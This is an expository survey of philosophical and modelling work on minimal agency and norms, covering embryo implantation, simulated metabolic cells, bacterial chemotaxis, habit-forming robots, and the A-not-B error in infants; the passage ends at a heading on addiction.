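Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher place the start of the embryo's agency at implantation, when the embryo attaches to the lining of the womb. It releases a hormone, human chorionic gonadotropin, that removes substances preventing it from sticking. The embryo then rolls along the lining until it detects a suitable place, while some cells of the lining change into specialised types that support the attachment. The embryo and the lining have to coordinate within a short period, and about three quarters of pregnancy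 losses occur at this stage. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher conclude that the embryo meets all three conditions because it has made its own boundary, acts on the chemical signals around it, and does so according to the norms of its metabolism and gene expression.

This is a good case for calling the embryo an agent, but it does not settle where the embryo ends. The same hormone keeps the mother's ovary producing progesterone, which maintains the lining the embryo depends on. Under the clause about networks, these processes in the mother's body seem to belong to the embryo's network as well as her own. Barandiaran and colleagues allow autonomous systems to overlap and to contain one another, so this result is consistent with the definition. But the definition then no longer picks out a single individual, and there may be several correct answers as to which individual is acting.

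The asymmetry condition must also be applied carefully here, because it says that the environment typically does not modulate the coupling, and the embryo's environment is another organism that does. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher note that researchers cannot yet tell whether the embryo or the mother contributes more to implantation. The equations can describe this case if each organism has its own version of the third equation. Asymmetry then means only that the embryo controls some conditions of the coupling, whether or not its mother controls more.

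### Whether the observer has gone

Other critics doubt that the definition makes agency independent of an observer, or that it avoids the terms it was meant to explain. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that the definition still relies on notions such as action and norms, and so is neither fully naturalistic nor minimal. The objection is fair to the three conditions but less so to the generative definition, which refers only to processes, constraints and what maintains what. One can still doubt that facts about maintenance amount to norms, but that is Hume's objection and not a problem of circularity. Barzegar and colleagues propose instead that an agent is a system that processes information and models its surroundings in preparation for later interactions. By their own account, a system of four electrons could qualify, so their definition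 is much broader than the ordinary meaning of "agent".

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, criticize the definition more broadly, drawing on research in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error to obtain rewards. They split the definition into four properties by separating adaptivity from normativity. They argue, without formal proof, that each property depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices they consider arbitrary. Someone could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has exactly that goal, or even that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires another choice.

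Barandiaran and colleagues can answer these examples because their 2009 definition derives the norm from a system's internal organisation, whereas Abel and colleagues consider only its inputs and outputs. Behaviour alone may well fit any number of goals, but the rock has no network of processes that would run down without one another, so it has no norms, whatever goals an observer can imagine for it. The reply on adaptivity is similar. Abel and colleagues say that whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in its behaviour one decides to count, but the definition counts only those that help to maintain the system.

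Abel and colleagues' argument about boundaries is harder to dismiss. They repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. The network clause excludes a stick that the person has just picked up, but it is unclear whether it excludes the beaver's dam or the embryo's share of the mother's body. On the source of action, they cite work showing that whether a causal model reveals an agent can depend on the choice of variables. A modeller makes such a choice by moving the angle of the bird's wings from the parameters into the bird's state, and the generative definition provides no way to decide which choice is correct.

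## Simulated cells that set and follow their own norms, 2010 to 2014

Under the 2009 definition, an agent regulates its interactions by norms that come from its own viability conditions. Barandiaran and Egbert noted that no model had yet shown in detail how chemical reactions could set such a norm and how behaviour could then follow it. They built one of a simulated cell, with a single equation for its whole metabolism. They could use the cell's reaction rates to calculate how much danger it was in and how much its swimming helped.

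### Two faults in earlier models

In models based on Ashby's region of survival, an organism that crosses the boundary is dead, so it cannot fail and then recover. Di Paolo's adaptivity allows recovery, but Barandiaran and Egbert object that his definition does not specify how close to the boundary is "sufficiently close", or how to measure a system's tendency to approach it.

The other fault was that models separated setting norms from following them. Some modellers set the limits of survival by hand and studied behaviour that stayed within them. Others let the limits arise from simulated chemistry but gave the cell no behaviour to respond with. Randall Beer, a leading modeller of adaptive behaviour, admitted that the separation was somewhat artificial, but thought it reasonable to take an animal's existence for granted while studying what it does.

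Barandiaran and Egbert's earlier work linked metabolism to behaviour, but with crude limits on viability, such as the point at which the membrane bursts. They argue that a real organism loses viability sooner, when decay begins to outpace self-maintenance, though it may still be intact. They also use an imagined cell to illustrate how chemistry can set a limit. Above 57°C, the cell's reactions run so fast that it cannot release its waste in time, and it bursts. If the reactions had different rates, the limit would be at a different temperature.

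### A metabolism in one equation

The model cell contains a chemical, A, that stands for all the molecules of its metabolism taken together. It feeds on F, which stands for all the matter and energy it needs. Two units of A turn one unit of F into a third unit of A, so A promotes its own production. The reaction can also run backwards, turning three units of A into two units of A and one of F. Meanwhile, A decays into waste. If [A] and [F] are the concentrations of the two chemicals, [A] changes at the rate

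d[A]/dt = −kb[A]³/6 + kf[F][A]²/2 − kd[A]

The three terms stand, in order, for the backward reaction, the production of A from food, and decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set the constants at kb = 0.45 and kf = kd = 1, which gives

d[A]/dt = −0.075[A]³ + 0.5[F][A]² − [A]

Suppose [A] is 5. The backward reaction and decay together remove A at a rate of 9.375 + 5 = 14.375. When [F] is 1.0, the cell produces A at a rate of 12.5, so [A] falls at a rate of 1.875 and the cell shrinks. When [F] is 1.4, production rises to 17.5, so [A] rises at a rate of 3.125 and the cell grows. Cells with the same internal state can therefore shrink or grow depending on the local [F].

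At equilibrium, the rate of change is zero. One equilibrium is [A] = 0, since a cell with no A cannot make any. Dividing the equation by [A] shows that any others must satisfy

0.075[A]² − 0.5[F][A] + 1 = 0

With [F] = 1.4, the solutions are

[A] = (0.7 ± √(0.49 − 0.3)) / 0.15

or about 1.76 and 7.57. The higher value is stable, because the cell shrinks back to it from above and grows back to it from below. The lower value is unstable. A cell with slightly more than 1.76 grows towards 7.57, and a cell with slightly less dwindles towards zero.

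These solutions exist only if (0.5[F])² is at least 0.3, so [F] must be at least √1.2, or about 1.095. Barandiaran and Egbert give the threshold as 1.09. Below it, the cell always decays, however much A it starts with. The threshold depends on the reaction rates, and would rise to about 1.55 if A decayed twice as fast. Barandiaran and Egbert chose this set of reactions because it has two stable states, so the model does not show that a metabolism must have such a threshold.

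### How much trouble the cell is in

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the possible combinations of [A] and [F] into regions according to what will happen to the cell. The cell is dead when [A] = 0. A living cell may be in any of the following regions, two of which are parts of the precarious region.

| Region | What happens to the cell | What determines the region |
|---|---|---|
| Viable | It survives if the food concentration stays as it is | Its metabolism |
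| Precarious | It dies if the food concentration stays as it is, but could survive if the concentration changed | Its metabolism |
| Terminal | It dies however the food concentration changes | Its metabolism and the fastest possible rise in [F] |
| Adaptive (part of the precarious region) | Its behaviour can bring it back to the viable region | Its metabolism, behaviour and surroundings |
| Futile (part of the precarious region) | It dies, because its behaviour cannot change its conditions enough | Its metabolism, behaviour and surroundings |

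How much food a cell needs depends on its state. Under the rate equation, a cell with [A] = 2 recovers only if [F] is above 1.3, while a cell with [A] = 1 needs more than 2.15. If [F] could jump to any level at once, enough food could rescue any living cell, and there would be no terminal region. Barandiaran and Egbert assume that something in the cell, such as how much food its membrane can let through, limits how fast [F] can rise. The edge of the terminal region depends on this assumption, which is not in the rate equation.

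To measure how much trouble a cell is in, they introduce the normative field. For each point in the precarious region, the field gives the smallest steady increase in [F] that would bring the cell into the viable region before it is too late. When [F] is 1.0, a cell takes about 4.3 units of the model's time to fall from [A] = 5 to [A] = 2, so a slow improvement may save it. When [F] is 0.5, the same fall takes only 0.9 units. [F] must then rise further in less time, so the field is stronger.

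This answers the complaint that viability limits allow no degrees of failure, at least for a cell with one kind of food. If an organism is short of both food and warmth, the smallest sufficient change depends on how one weighs a gram of sugar against a degree of temperature. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that they have no universal method for finding the field when several environmental variables matter. They add that the regions may move during an organism's life, as when an animal gradually exposed to a poison comes to tolerate a dose that would once have killed it.

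### Swimming with and against the norm

Barandiaran and Egbert define behaviour as norm-following when its effect correlates positively with the normative field. In this model, a cell in the precarious region follows its norm when its movement increases [F] and acts against the norm when its movement reduces [F].

They tested the definition on simulated swimmers that run and tumble like *E. coli*. At each step, the program calculates how much [F] at the swimmer's position has changed over the last hundredth of a time unit, and adds a small random error. If the result is zero or positive, the swimmer keeps running. Otherwise it tumbles, unless it has just tumbled. Three swimmers started at different distances from the food's peak and swam for five time units.

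One swimmer first moved slightly down the gradient, and its [A] fell to about 2. It then moved up the gradient, but too slowly, and entered the terminal region. Another started in the precarious region and made two mistakes. It moved up the gradient for a while, then away from the peak, before turning back and reaching the viable region. It then left that region, but returned and stayed. The third swimmer also survived in the viable region.

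All-or-nothing limits could not describe a case like the swimmer that erred twice, because it failed by a standard that came from its own metabolism and still survived. The swimmer that died was following its norm by the end, so following a norm does not guarantee survival.

Under this definition, the normative field is zero throughout the viable region. A cell there that makes the second mistake, swimming away from food, therefore does nothing against its norm until it crosses the edge. Barandiaran and Egbert call such behaviour neutral, but a cell heading for the edge at full speed already seems to be going wrong. A field that took account of where the cell was heading could capture this.

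To map the adaptive and futile regions, they replaced the erratic swimmer with one that heads straight for the peak, where [F] is 2.0, and slows as it gets closer. If it starts with [A] = 5 and [F] = 1.0, it reaches the threshold of 1.095 after about 0.7 time units, while [A] is still above 4, and it survives, so it started in the adaptive region. If it starts with [A] = 2 and [F] = 0.5, it takes about 4.2 time units to reach the threshold, and by then [A] has fallen below 0.1. Even at the peak, a cell needs an [A] of about 1.1 to recover, so this one started in the futile region and could not have survived, although it followed its norm throughout.

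### Norms that do not cause anything

Barandiaran and Egbert call the model cell's norms "virtual" because nothing inside the cell represents the normative field or pushes the cell along it. They hold that the norms come from the cell's organisation but have no causal or regulatory effect themselves. Finding the field requires working out what would happen to the cell under various conditions and what change would prevent its death.

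A virtual norm can still be a fact about the cell. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Its fragility depends on how its molecules hold together, just as the cell's norm depends on its reaction rates. But if norms have no effects, a biologist cannot explain why the cell swam towards food by saying that it ought to. The explanation has to mention the cell's sensors and motors, and the norm can be used only to judge the result.

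The norm cannot cause anything, but the chemical processes it depends on can, so it matters how the sensors and motors relate to the metabolism. A shortage of A, for example, could change how a real cell swims.

### A cell blind to its own norm

In the model, a shortage of A has no such effect. The swimmers respond to changes in [F] and ignore [A], so a starving cell and a well-fed one would make the same move if they sensed the same change. Barandiaran and Egbert's main objection to their own model is that the cell follows its norm blindly, because the processes that set the norm don't influence the swimming. They ask whether such a system can count as an agent. Natural selection may have tuned such swimming so that it usually helps, but the individual cell's needs play no part in it.

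Blind swimming works only because more food is always better in the model. The model also does not clearly meet the other conditions of the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and Egbert concede in a footnote that one self-promoting reaction may not be enough to make an individual, and that a swimmer driven entirely by its surroundings does not meet the condition of asymmetry. By their own standards, the simulated cell illustrates normativity but is probably not an agent.

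As a remedy, they propose making behaviour sensitive to [A], or to [A] and [F] together. They had already worked on a model of this kind with Di Paolo.

### Steering by metabolism

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo's *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010) simulates chemotaxis, movement towards or away from chemicals, in bacteria with no sensors for anything outside them. Each bacterium takes in material and a source of energy and uses them to make more of a catalyst that drives its metabolism. Its chance of tumbling at each step is proportional to the concentration of this catalyst. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles so often that it stays roughly in place, while a hungry one runs further between tumbles and wanders at random until it finds food.

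In each trial, 100 of these bacteria started evenly spread over a square environment. They gathered around a source of food, although none could detect which way its concentration was rising. When the researchers added another usable food everywhere, the bacteria no longer gathered at the source, because they already had enough food to keep tumbling where they were.

The researchers then put a different food in each of two corners, and the bacteria collected in both. Halfway through the trial, the researchers added a chemical that prevented the bacteria from using one of the foods. The bacteria left that corner but still collected in the other. In another test, the researchers spread food evenly and added a toxin that was most concentrated at one point, and the bacteria moved away from that point. They needed no special detector for the toxin because it slowed their metabolism, which made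 them run.

The bacteria's history also affects what attracts them. In one experiment, they could use a food on the right only after picking up another chemical from a strip on the left. The food attracted only the bacteria that had visited the strip. In the most complicated environment, two resources increased in different directions and a toxin covered part of the area. The bacteria collected where the combination of all three let their metabolism run well, rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

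Egbert and colleagues conclude that such a cell can respond appropriately to a chemical that neither it nor its ancestors have met. *Behavioral metabolution* (2012), by the same three researchers, describes the link between metabolism and behaviour as a way of evaluating a new situation as the cell meets it. By the same mechanism, an unusable chemical such as D-fucose would not keep these bacteria in place, because it would not increase their catalyst.

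This answers the charge of blindness well, because the state of the metabolism both helps to set the norm and changes what the cell does. But the modellers chose the direction of the link between metabolism and behaviour. If more catalyst made a bacterium tumble less, it would run when well fed and stay put when starving. Its behaviour would still depend on its metabolism, but would usually make its condition worse. Sensitivity to the metabolism therefore does not ensure that a cell will follow its norm. In nature, selection probably explains why the link helps the cell.

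Sensitivity to the metabolism alone can also be a form of blindness. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used almost the same metabolism as the model with A and F, but added a rule that the cell bursts if [A] becomes too high. More food is then no longer always better. He compared four ways of controlling [F], after searching for the settings that best kept each kind of cell alive:

- The cell moves [F] towards a fixed target, regardless of [A].
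- It increases [F] when [A] is below a target and reduces it when [A] is above.
- It increases [F] when [A] is falling and reduces it when [A] is rising.
- It responds to the change in [A] when [A] is low, and to [F] when [A] is high.

The simpler methods can fail, as in one starting state with a shortage of A. A cell that aims for a fixed [F] reduces its food when it briefly needs more, and starves. A cell that aims for a fixed [A] keeps increasing its food until [A] is near the target. By then, there is too much food to reduce in time, and the cell bursts. A cell that responds to the change in [A] survives, but it settles at an unstable equilibrium where a small disturbance could kill it.

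The cell that switches between methods survived from more starting states than any of the others, and in the example runs it settled safely inside the viable region. The switching method has six adjustable settings while each of the others has two, so some of its advantage may come from greater flexibility. But Egbert also expects an advantage on general grounds, because the right change in food depends on both [A] and [F], and a cell that responds to only one of them lacks information it needs.

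### How real bacteria steer

Adler's 1969 experiments on *E. coli* seemed to show that bacteria do not steer by their metabolism. The bacteria approached some chemicals they could not use and ignored some that they used extensively. Some mutants could metabolize a chemical but no longer swam towards it. According to Egbert and colleagues, most researchers then concentrated on the path from membrane receptors to the motors and treated it as independent of metabolism.

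Later evidence complicated this picture. Adler had found that *E. coli* was not attracted to glycerol, although the bacterium metabolizes it, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues observed attraction at similar concentrations. The attraction of *E. coli* to oxygen depends on its using the oxygen. Bacteria that lack most of the usual signalling pathway can still perform a limited form of chemotaxis. This may work through fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism that acts directly on the motor and makes tumbling more likely. The 2010 model has the same kind of link between metabolism and the motor, but Egbert and colleagues say that experiments have yet to test whether the fumarate link steers the cell.

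The evidence is clearer in *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium whose movement seems to depend mainly on its metabolism. It ignores chemicals that resemble its foods but cannot be used. If researchers prevent it from metabolizing one food, it stops approaching that food but still approaches others. A plentiful supply of another food also stops it from approaching any of the attractants tested. The 2010 model reproduced the effects of blocking the metabolism of one food and of supplying another, but this does not show that the bacterium uses the same mechanism.

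Egbert reports that *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* also needs to metabolize certain sugars to move towards them, and that it appears to use both kinds of steering. The same cell may therefore swim towards one chemical regardless of its needs, but respond to those needs when it approaches another.

Egbert suggests an experiment that could help show whether bacteria's steering depends on their metabolism. Researchers could starve some bacteria and overfeed others, then place them all on the same gradient and watch how they spread out. If steering did not depend on metabolism, earlier feeding should make no difference. In his simulations, earlier feeding changed how every kind of cell spread out except the one that responded only to food.

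### What a simulation can show

The simulations show that a cell can gather around food without special sensors, and that a standard based on survival need not be all-or-nothing. Egbert and colleagues call their model a proof of concept and do not claim that it describes the mechanism in any particular bacterium. Its simulated bacteria spend no energy on swimming and never use up the food around them. The researchers had not tested whether the results would hold if the model's parameters changed.

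Finding the same regions in a living cell would be difficult, partly because biologists often cannot tell when a cell has died. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025) gives the examples of dormant cells and of cells whose mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, have developed porous outer membranes. Biologists used to think that a cell with porous mitochondria was bound to die, but later work showed that it can recover if enough mitochondria survive. A cell that can recover is in the precarious region, although biologists would once have placed it in the terminal one.

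The equation does not give a moment of death either. As [A] gets close to zero, it falls by roughly the same proportion in each unit of time, so it never reaches zero. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) distinguish dying, a process within the region where an organism is alive, from death, the moment it leaves that region. The model with A and F describes dying well, but to say when the cell is dead, a modeller would have to choose a value of [A] below which it no longer counts as a cell.

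Researchers also disagree about whether the model's norms come from the cell. In *Deriving the intrinsic viability constraint of an emergent individual from first principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) distinguish limits that a modeller defines from outside from those that arise from the individual's own organisation. They list Barandiaran and Egbert's model among those with external limits. This seems too harsh for the threshold at 1.095, which follows from the reaction rates. It is fairer for the cell itself, since the modellers simply declared that A stood for a cell.

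As an alternative, Beer and colleagues use the Game of Life, a computer grid in which each square turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A small pattern called a glider keeps re-forming as it moves across the grid, although gliders are not part of the rules. The researchers can derive the glider's limits from those rules by checking which surroundings let it re-form and which destroy it. But a glider does nothing to avoid a collision that will destroy it. This brings back the separation between limits and behaviour that Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to remove.

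Being able to measure a norm also doesn't show that the norm exists. A similar equation could describe a candle flame, with heat in place of A and wax in place of F. It would give the amount of extra wax the flame needs at each moment, but it wouldn't show whether the flame ought to keep burning. The simulated cell has even less at stake than the flame, because [A] is a number in a computer's memory, and the computer runs just as well when [A] is close to zero.

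## Norms of habit and bodily skill, 2006 to 2025

The simulated cell's only norm was to get enough food to go on existing. Much of what animals do has little effect on their survival. A woman who throws a dart and misses the board has failed, but she is no more likely to die as a result. If she always walks home on the left side of the street, she may feel that something is wrong when roadworks force her onto the right, even though both sides are equally safe. From the mid-2000s, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and others argued that behaviour has its own norms, called sensorimotor norms. These arise in the loop by which an animal's movements change what it senses and what it senses changes how it moves.

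Barandiaran and Rama's 2025 preprint, *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, traces this possibility to nervous systems and muscles. Muscles let an animal make reversible movements. If it turns its head and then turns it back, it sees much the same thing as before, and it can build reliable patterns of behaviour on such regularities. The 2009 definition of agency had allowed for networks made of these patterns instead of chemical reactions, but with little explanation of how they would work.

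### A habit that keeps itself going

The simplest case is a single habit. Habits were once central to psychology, and William James called animals "bundles of habit". Behaviourists later reduced a habit to the probability that a stimulus will trigger a response. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) return to a richer notion and compare a habit to a path across a field. Walkers wear down the grass, and the bare ground makes later walkers more likely to go the same way. Similarly, repeating a movement strengthens the brain connections and muscles that produce it, so it becomes more likely to recur.

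A habit therefore survives only under certain conditions. *Bringing Forth Within* gives the rate of repetition and particular physical and social surroundings as examples. A pianist who plays a piece every week will remember how to play it, but she will probably lose it if she plays it only once every five years or has no piano. Her body would survive that loss but the habit would not, so by the habit's own standard practice counts as success and a long gap as failure.

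This standard can also favour one of several equally useful actions. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran wrote that people prefer some ways of reaching a goal because they are "habitual and comfortable". That would explain the woman's preference for the left side of the street. So far, however, the argument does not distinguish a habit from a candle flame, which also maintains itself.

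### Robots that repeat themselves

Egbert and Barandiaran simulated the process with a record of past movement that they call an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. A robot's sensor readings and motor settings define a point in an abstract space with one axis for each sensor and motor. As the robot moves, the program adds markers, called nodes, to this space. Each node stores the robot's state at that moment, the direction and speed at which the state was changing, and a weight that starts at zero.

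When the robot later comes close to the same state, the node makes the motors change as they did before. It also draws the robot's state towards the recorded one, so a small disturbance does not take the robot off its old path. If several nodes are close, the motors follow an average in which nearer and heavier nodes count for more.

The weight *w* of a node changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*d*

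where *d* measures how close the robot's present state is to the node. It is 1 at the node itself, about 0.15 at a distance of 0.05 on axes that run from 0 to 1, and almost zero at a distance of 0.1. A node therefore gains 9 units of weight for each unit of time the robot spends exactly there, and loses 1 for each unit it spends far away. To keep its weight, it needs the robot to be there about a tenth of the time. After 1,000 units of time without a visit, a new node has only about 15 per cent of its original influence. A pattern of movement lasts only if it keeps bringing the robot back to the nodes that produce it.

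In one experiment, the robot had one motor and one light sensor and could move only along a line. For 20 units of time, the researchers drove it back and forth on one side of a light. They then let the medium control the motor, and the robot kept moving at about the same rhythm and distance from the light. When they put it back at its starting point, it soon returned to this pattern.

Another robot had two wheels and two light sensors. The researchers trained it for 100 units of time to approach the light directly, to approach it with a wiggle, or to avoid it. Every 50 units of time they moved it to a random place. The robot kept doing roughly what it had learned, for longer than the nodes could have stayed effective without reinforcement.

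The last experiment involved no training. The researchers filled the medium with 5,000 nodes, produced by random walks, and started the robot from many different positions. It settled into repetitive movements, which they sorted by eye into five types. In one type, the robot traced a square with rounded corners around the light. Some habits didn't last. In another run, the robot circled in tight loops that came slightly closer to the light each time, until it reached a region where different nodes began to control its movement.

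The simulation shows that strengthening behaviour through repetition is enough to produce lasting patterns without any reward, and that these patterns fit the robot's body and surroundings. It doesn't show that repetition strengthens behaviour, since the researchers wrote that rule into the program. Egbert and Barandiaran point out that the habit includes the movement and the surroundings that make it possible, as well as the nodes. If something prevents the robot from performing the movement, the nodes fade and the habit disappears.

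### Whether a habit is an agent

Egbert's *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (2018), from the University of Auckland, applies the three conditions of the 2009 definition to self-maintaining patterns in such a robot. The candidate for agency is the pattern rather than the robot. On individuality, Egbert argues that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals. On normativity, he argues that they can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their own viability, which a candle flame does not do.

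He treats interactional asymmetry, the remaining condition, as closely connected with normativity. This is reasonable because the light and the pattern both affect how the robot moves. If the pattern changes the robot's response to the light in a way that preserves the pattern, that is a reason to count the pattern rather than the light as the source of the interaction.

Egbert compares this kind of adaptation with bacterial swimming, which may or may not depend on the cell's metabolism. In the 2010 simulation, a hungry cell swam further, which made it more likely to find food. In the 2014 model, a habit's condition also affects behaviour, because the weights of its nodes influence the robot's movement, but the effect doesn't help the habit survive. A node that isn't reinforced by repetition loses influence to its neighbours, so a habit that is close to disappearing is less able to bring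 about the repetition it needs.

A single habit might meet all three conditions, but Barandiaran and Rama write that it "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". Nail-biting, for example, uses a person's hands and nervous system, and it can persist whether or not it benefits them. Egbert and Barandiaran had left open whether one habit was enough for agency or many interrelated ones were needed. Barandiaran and Rama favour the second view.

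### A web of habits

In 2006, Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno described what is specific to cognition as the "adaptive preservation of a web of dynamic sensorimotor structures". Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed this idea of a network in 2017. They call its members sensorimotor schemes, meaning reliable patterns of sensing and moving, such as walking down a road. Schemes can prepare for, strengthen or inhibit one another. According to a passage that Barandiaran and Rama quote, these dependencies determine the conditions under which the network can continue, much as a cell's chemistry determines how much food or warmth it needs.

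Suppose a man gives up driving. He stops visiting his sister in the next village, and so stops playing cards with her and cooking the meals they used to share. His habit of driving helped sustain those habits as well as itself. On this account, the man's whole web of habits, rather than any single one, makes him the particular agent he is. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* suggests that people's experience of being agents also comes from this web.

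A habit can meet its own norm while harming the network of habits it belongs to. *Attention is all they need* (2024) notes that what sustains one habit can conflict with the coherence that sustains the agent's identity. For example, checking a phone every few minutes strengthens that habit but interrupts reading and conversation, which may then become harder to keep up.

A web of habits may not be precarious in the way a cell is. Many people can still ride a bicycle after twenty years without one, even if everything else in their lives has changed. A defender could reply that the skill is decaying very slowly, but that raises the same problem of timescale as the beaver's dam. The theory also doesn't specify how many habits a group needs, or how closely they must depend on one another, for the group to become a subject.

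### Goals as constraints on constraints

The persistence of the whole web of habits plays the role here that survival plays in accounts based on metabolism. But a person who opens the fridge wants a drink and is not trying to preserve that web. Barandiaran and Rama set out to explain specific goals like hers.

They consider the proposal that a goal is an attractor, a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If a goal were only that, an agent could never fail, because wherever it ended up would have been its goal, and the ultimate goal of every organism would be to die. A person who has drunk enough also turns to something else, whereas the ball stays at the bottom of the bowl.

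They propose that goals are second-order constraints. A constraint limits or biases how something can change. The length of a person's arm, her practised grip and the position of the fridge all constrain how she moves. A goal emerges from many such constraints and in turn biases how they work together. She could walk, reach and grasp in many orders, and the goal of having a drink favours the orders that lead to one.

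Barandiaran and Rama compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket. The slopes guide the ball, but its weight also changes the slopes, and once it reaches a hollow the blanket takes a new shape. The agent is the organisation that shapes the blanket, not the ball. The goal is the whole pattern of slopes, which they also describe as a tension between the present state and one that would satisfy the goal. Because this pattern exists in the present, an agent can have a goal that is impossible to reach, as when a migrating bird heads for a breeding ground that climate change has made unusable.

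The image of a ball coming to rest in a blanket's temporary hollows does not yet explain error, because something still has to determine whether the ball has stopped in the wrong one. Barandiaran and Rama look at how goals relate to one another and at what an agent does when it fails. They do not attempt a precise mathematical description that would settle the question.

In their main example, a guest at a party wants to drink ginger ale from a particular tall glass. She needs both the drink and the glass. She can look for the drink in the fridge, the pantry, a shop or a café, and if one fails, she can try another. If they all fail, she has failed to get ginger ale and must find another way to reach the goal it served. Iced tea might do if she was only thirsty, but perhaps not if the ginger ale was a nostalgic treat.

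Each goal is thus a means to a higher one, from coordinated muscle movements at the bottom to the maintenance of the whole sensorimotor organisation at the top. Barandiaran and Rama call this arrangement a heterarchy because real goals overlap and conflict rather than forming a strict ranking. They can use it to identify which goals a failure affects. For example, an empty fridge rules out one way of getting the drink, while a missing glass may ruin the whole plan.

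### From starting an action to stopping it

Barandiaran and Rama then set three requirements for behaviour to be teleological, that is, directed at a goal of the agent's own:

- **Initiation.** The goal must begin to shape the behaviour. If someone out for a walk finds a 50-euro note, her walk was not directed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is.
- **Modulated execution.** The agent must be able to adjust what it does in relation to the goal. It may compensate for small disturbances, such as stones on the pavement, or change its strategy, as when a blocked road forces it to take another route.
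- **Meaningful termination.** The way the behaviour ends must depend on whether the agent has reached the goal. After a success, the agent moves on to something else. After a failure, it may try again, adjust its method, use a different one or give up.

An agent need not do all these things every time. Someone who finds ginger ale in the fridge does not have to look in the pantry, but she must have been disposed to look elsewhere if it had not been there. The behaviour is teleological because these possibilities shape it throughout.

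Termination adds the most to the earlier accounts of purpose. The 1943 torpedo corrects its course, so it nearly meets the second requirement, but it has nothing to move on to after it hits the ship. Repetition can be evidence for or against having a goal. Someone who knocks on a door again is still trying to get an answer, but a soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun is no longer responding to the result. Giving up must also have consequences for the agent, such as frustration or relief, and affect what it does next, so a machine that records "failed" and stops does not qualify.

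These requirements concern what a system does, and a well-designed robot might meet many of them without having intrinsic norms. Barandiaran and Rama would deny that it had goals of its own if failure did not affect a precarious network that constituted its identity.

Barandiaran and Rama also suggest that pink noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones in a regular proportion, could be a measurable sign of teleological behaviour. They expect it wherever nested goals coordinate behaviour over many timescales, and researchers have found it in studies of intentional action. It could not be a sufficient test, however, because electronic components produce pink noise too.

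### Error as a failure of coordination

Barandiaran and Rama define error as incoordination. When a person opens a fridge, her leg must support her weight as she reaches, and her arm must bring her opening hand to the handle. Each movement presupposes others, and an error occurs when such a presupposition fails, either between movements or between a means and its end. They offer this account as an alternative to locating the standard for error in past selection.

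The account works well for a stumble but is harder to apply to someone who walks smoothly to a café that closed down yesterday. Her movements fit together, and her mistake is about the café. Barandiaran and Rama could answer that her walk, as a means of getting a drink, presupposed an open café. But then "incoordination" includes any mismatch between a plan and the world, and explains less than the word suggests.

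### Why infants search in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An adult hides a toy at place A, and an infant aged eight to twelve months finds it there. They repeat this at least three times. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A again.

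Infants are more likely to make the error after more searches at A. Older infants make it only after longer delays, about three seconds at eight months and five at ten months, and it usually disappears at around twelve months. Infants do not reliably make the error when they only have to look, which is evidence against the explanation that they do not know where the toy is. They also do better if they sit for the searches at A and stand for the search at B. If the experimenter moves them to the opposite side of the table after they have learned to search on their left, they find the toy at B, because B is now on their left.

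These results support an explanation by the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith. Searching at A builds a memory for that movement, while seeing the adult hide the toy at B leaves a memory that soon fades. After the delay, the memory for the practised movement is the stronger of the two. Changing the infant's posture or position changes how the old movement applies. On this view, the same processes produce the error and allow the infant to reach for a toy at all.

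Barandiaran and Rama interpret this as a conflict between two fields of tension, one centred on A and one on B. The infant looks towards B but moves towards A, so the parts of the search do not fit together. Under their requirements, this counts as a mistake and not just a movement in the wrong direction.

| What the requirements call for | Evidence from infants |
|---|---|
| Starting the behaviour | Infants search once they can get to the hiding places. Younger babies who cannot do so neither succeed nor fail. |
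| Compensating for disturbances | Infants redirect their movement when the target moves. |
| Finding another way round an obstacle | Infants do this on slopes and stairs, but Barandiaran and Rama found no study of it in the A-not-B task. |
| Responding to failure | Infants look at other people more just after a wrong search, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. |
| Repeating or adjusting the search | The error often lasts for five to seven trials before infants search at B. |
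| Trying a different strategy | Psychologists told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants go straight from A to B, but there is little published evidence. |
| Giving up | Some infants become upset or lose interest. Researchers often exclude these cases. |

The evidence is strong for how infants search but weaker for what they do after a search fails, which the account relies on heavily. Researchers could easily improve this weaker evidence by letting infants continue after a wrong search and recording what they do.

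The case also shows that a single movement can meet one norm and violate another. Reaching towards A repeats and strengthens the old habit, so it succeeds by the habit's own norm. It is an error only because the infant also wants the toy. The infant's reaction to the empty hiding place is some evidence of this, but Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that other goals, such as pleasing the adult, may be involved. They also cite researchers who argue that infants need such repetition to develop flexible behaviour, so the error may be useful over several months.

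Barandiaran and Rama reserve the term full intentional agency for agents that can reshape their own field of goals, by committing themselves to some and giving others less priority. They do not think the infants show it, because the infants pursue the toy but cannot reliably weaken the pull of A to get it.

### The problem of addiction

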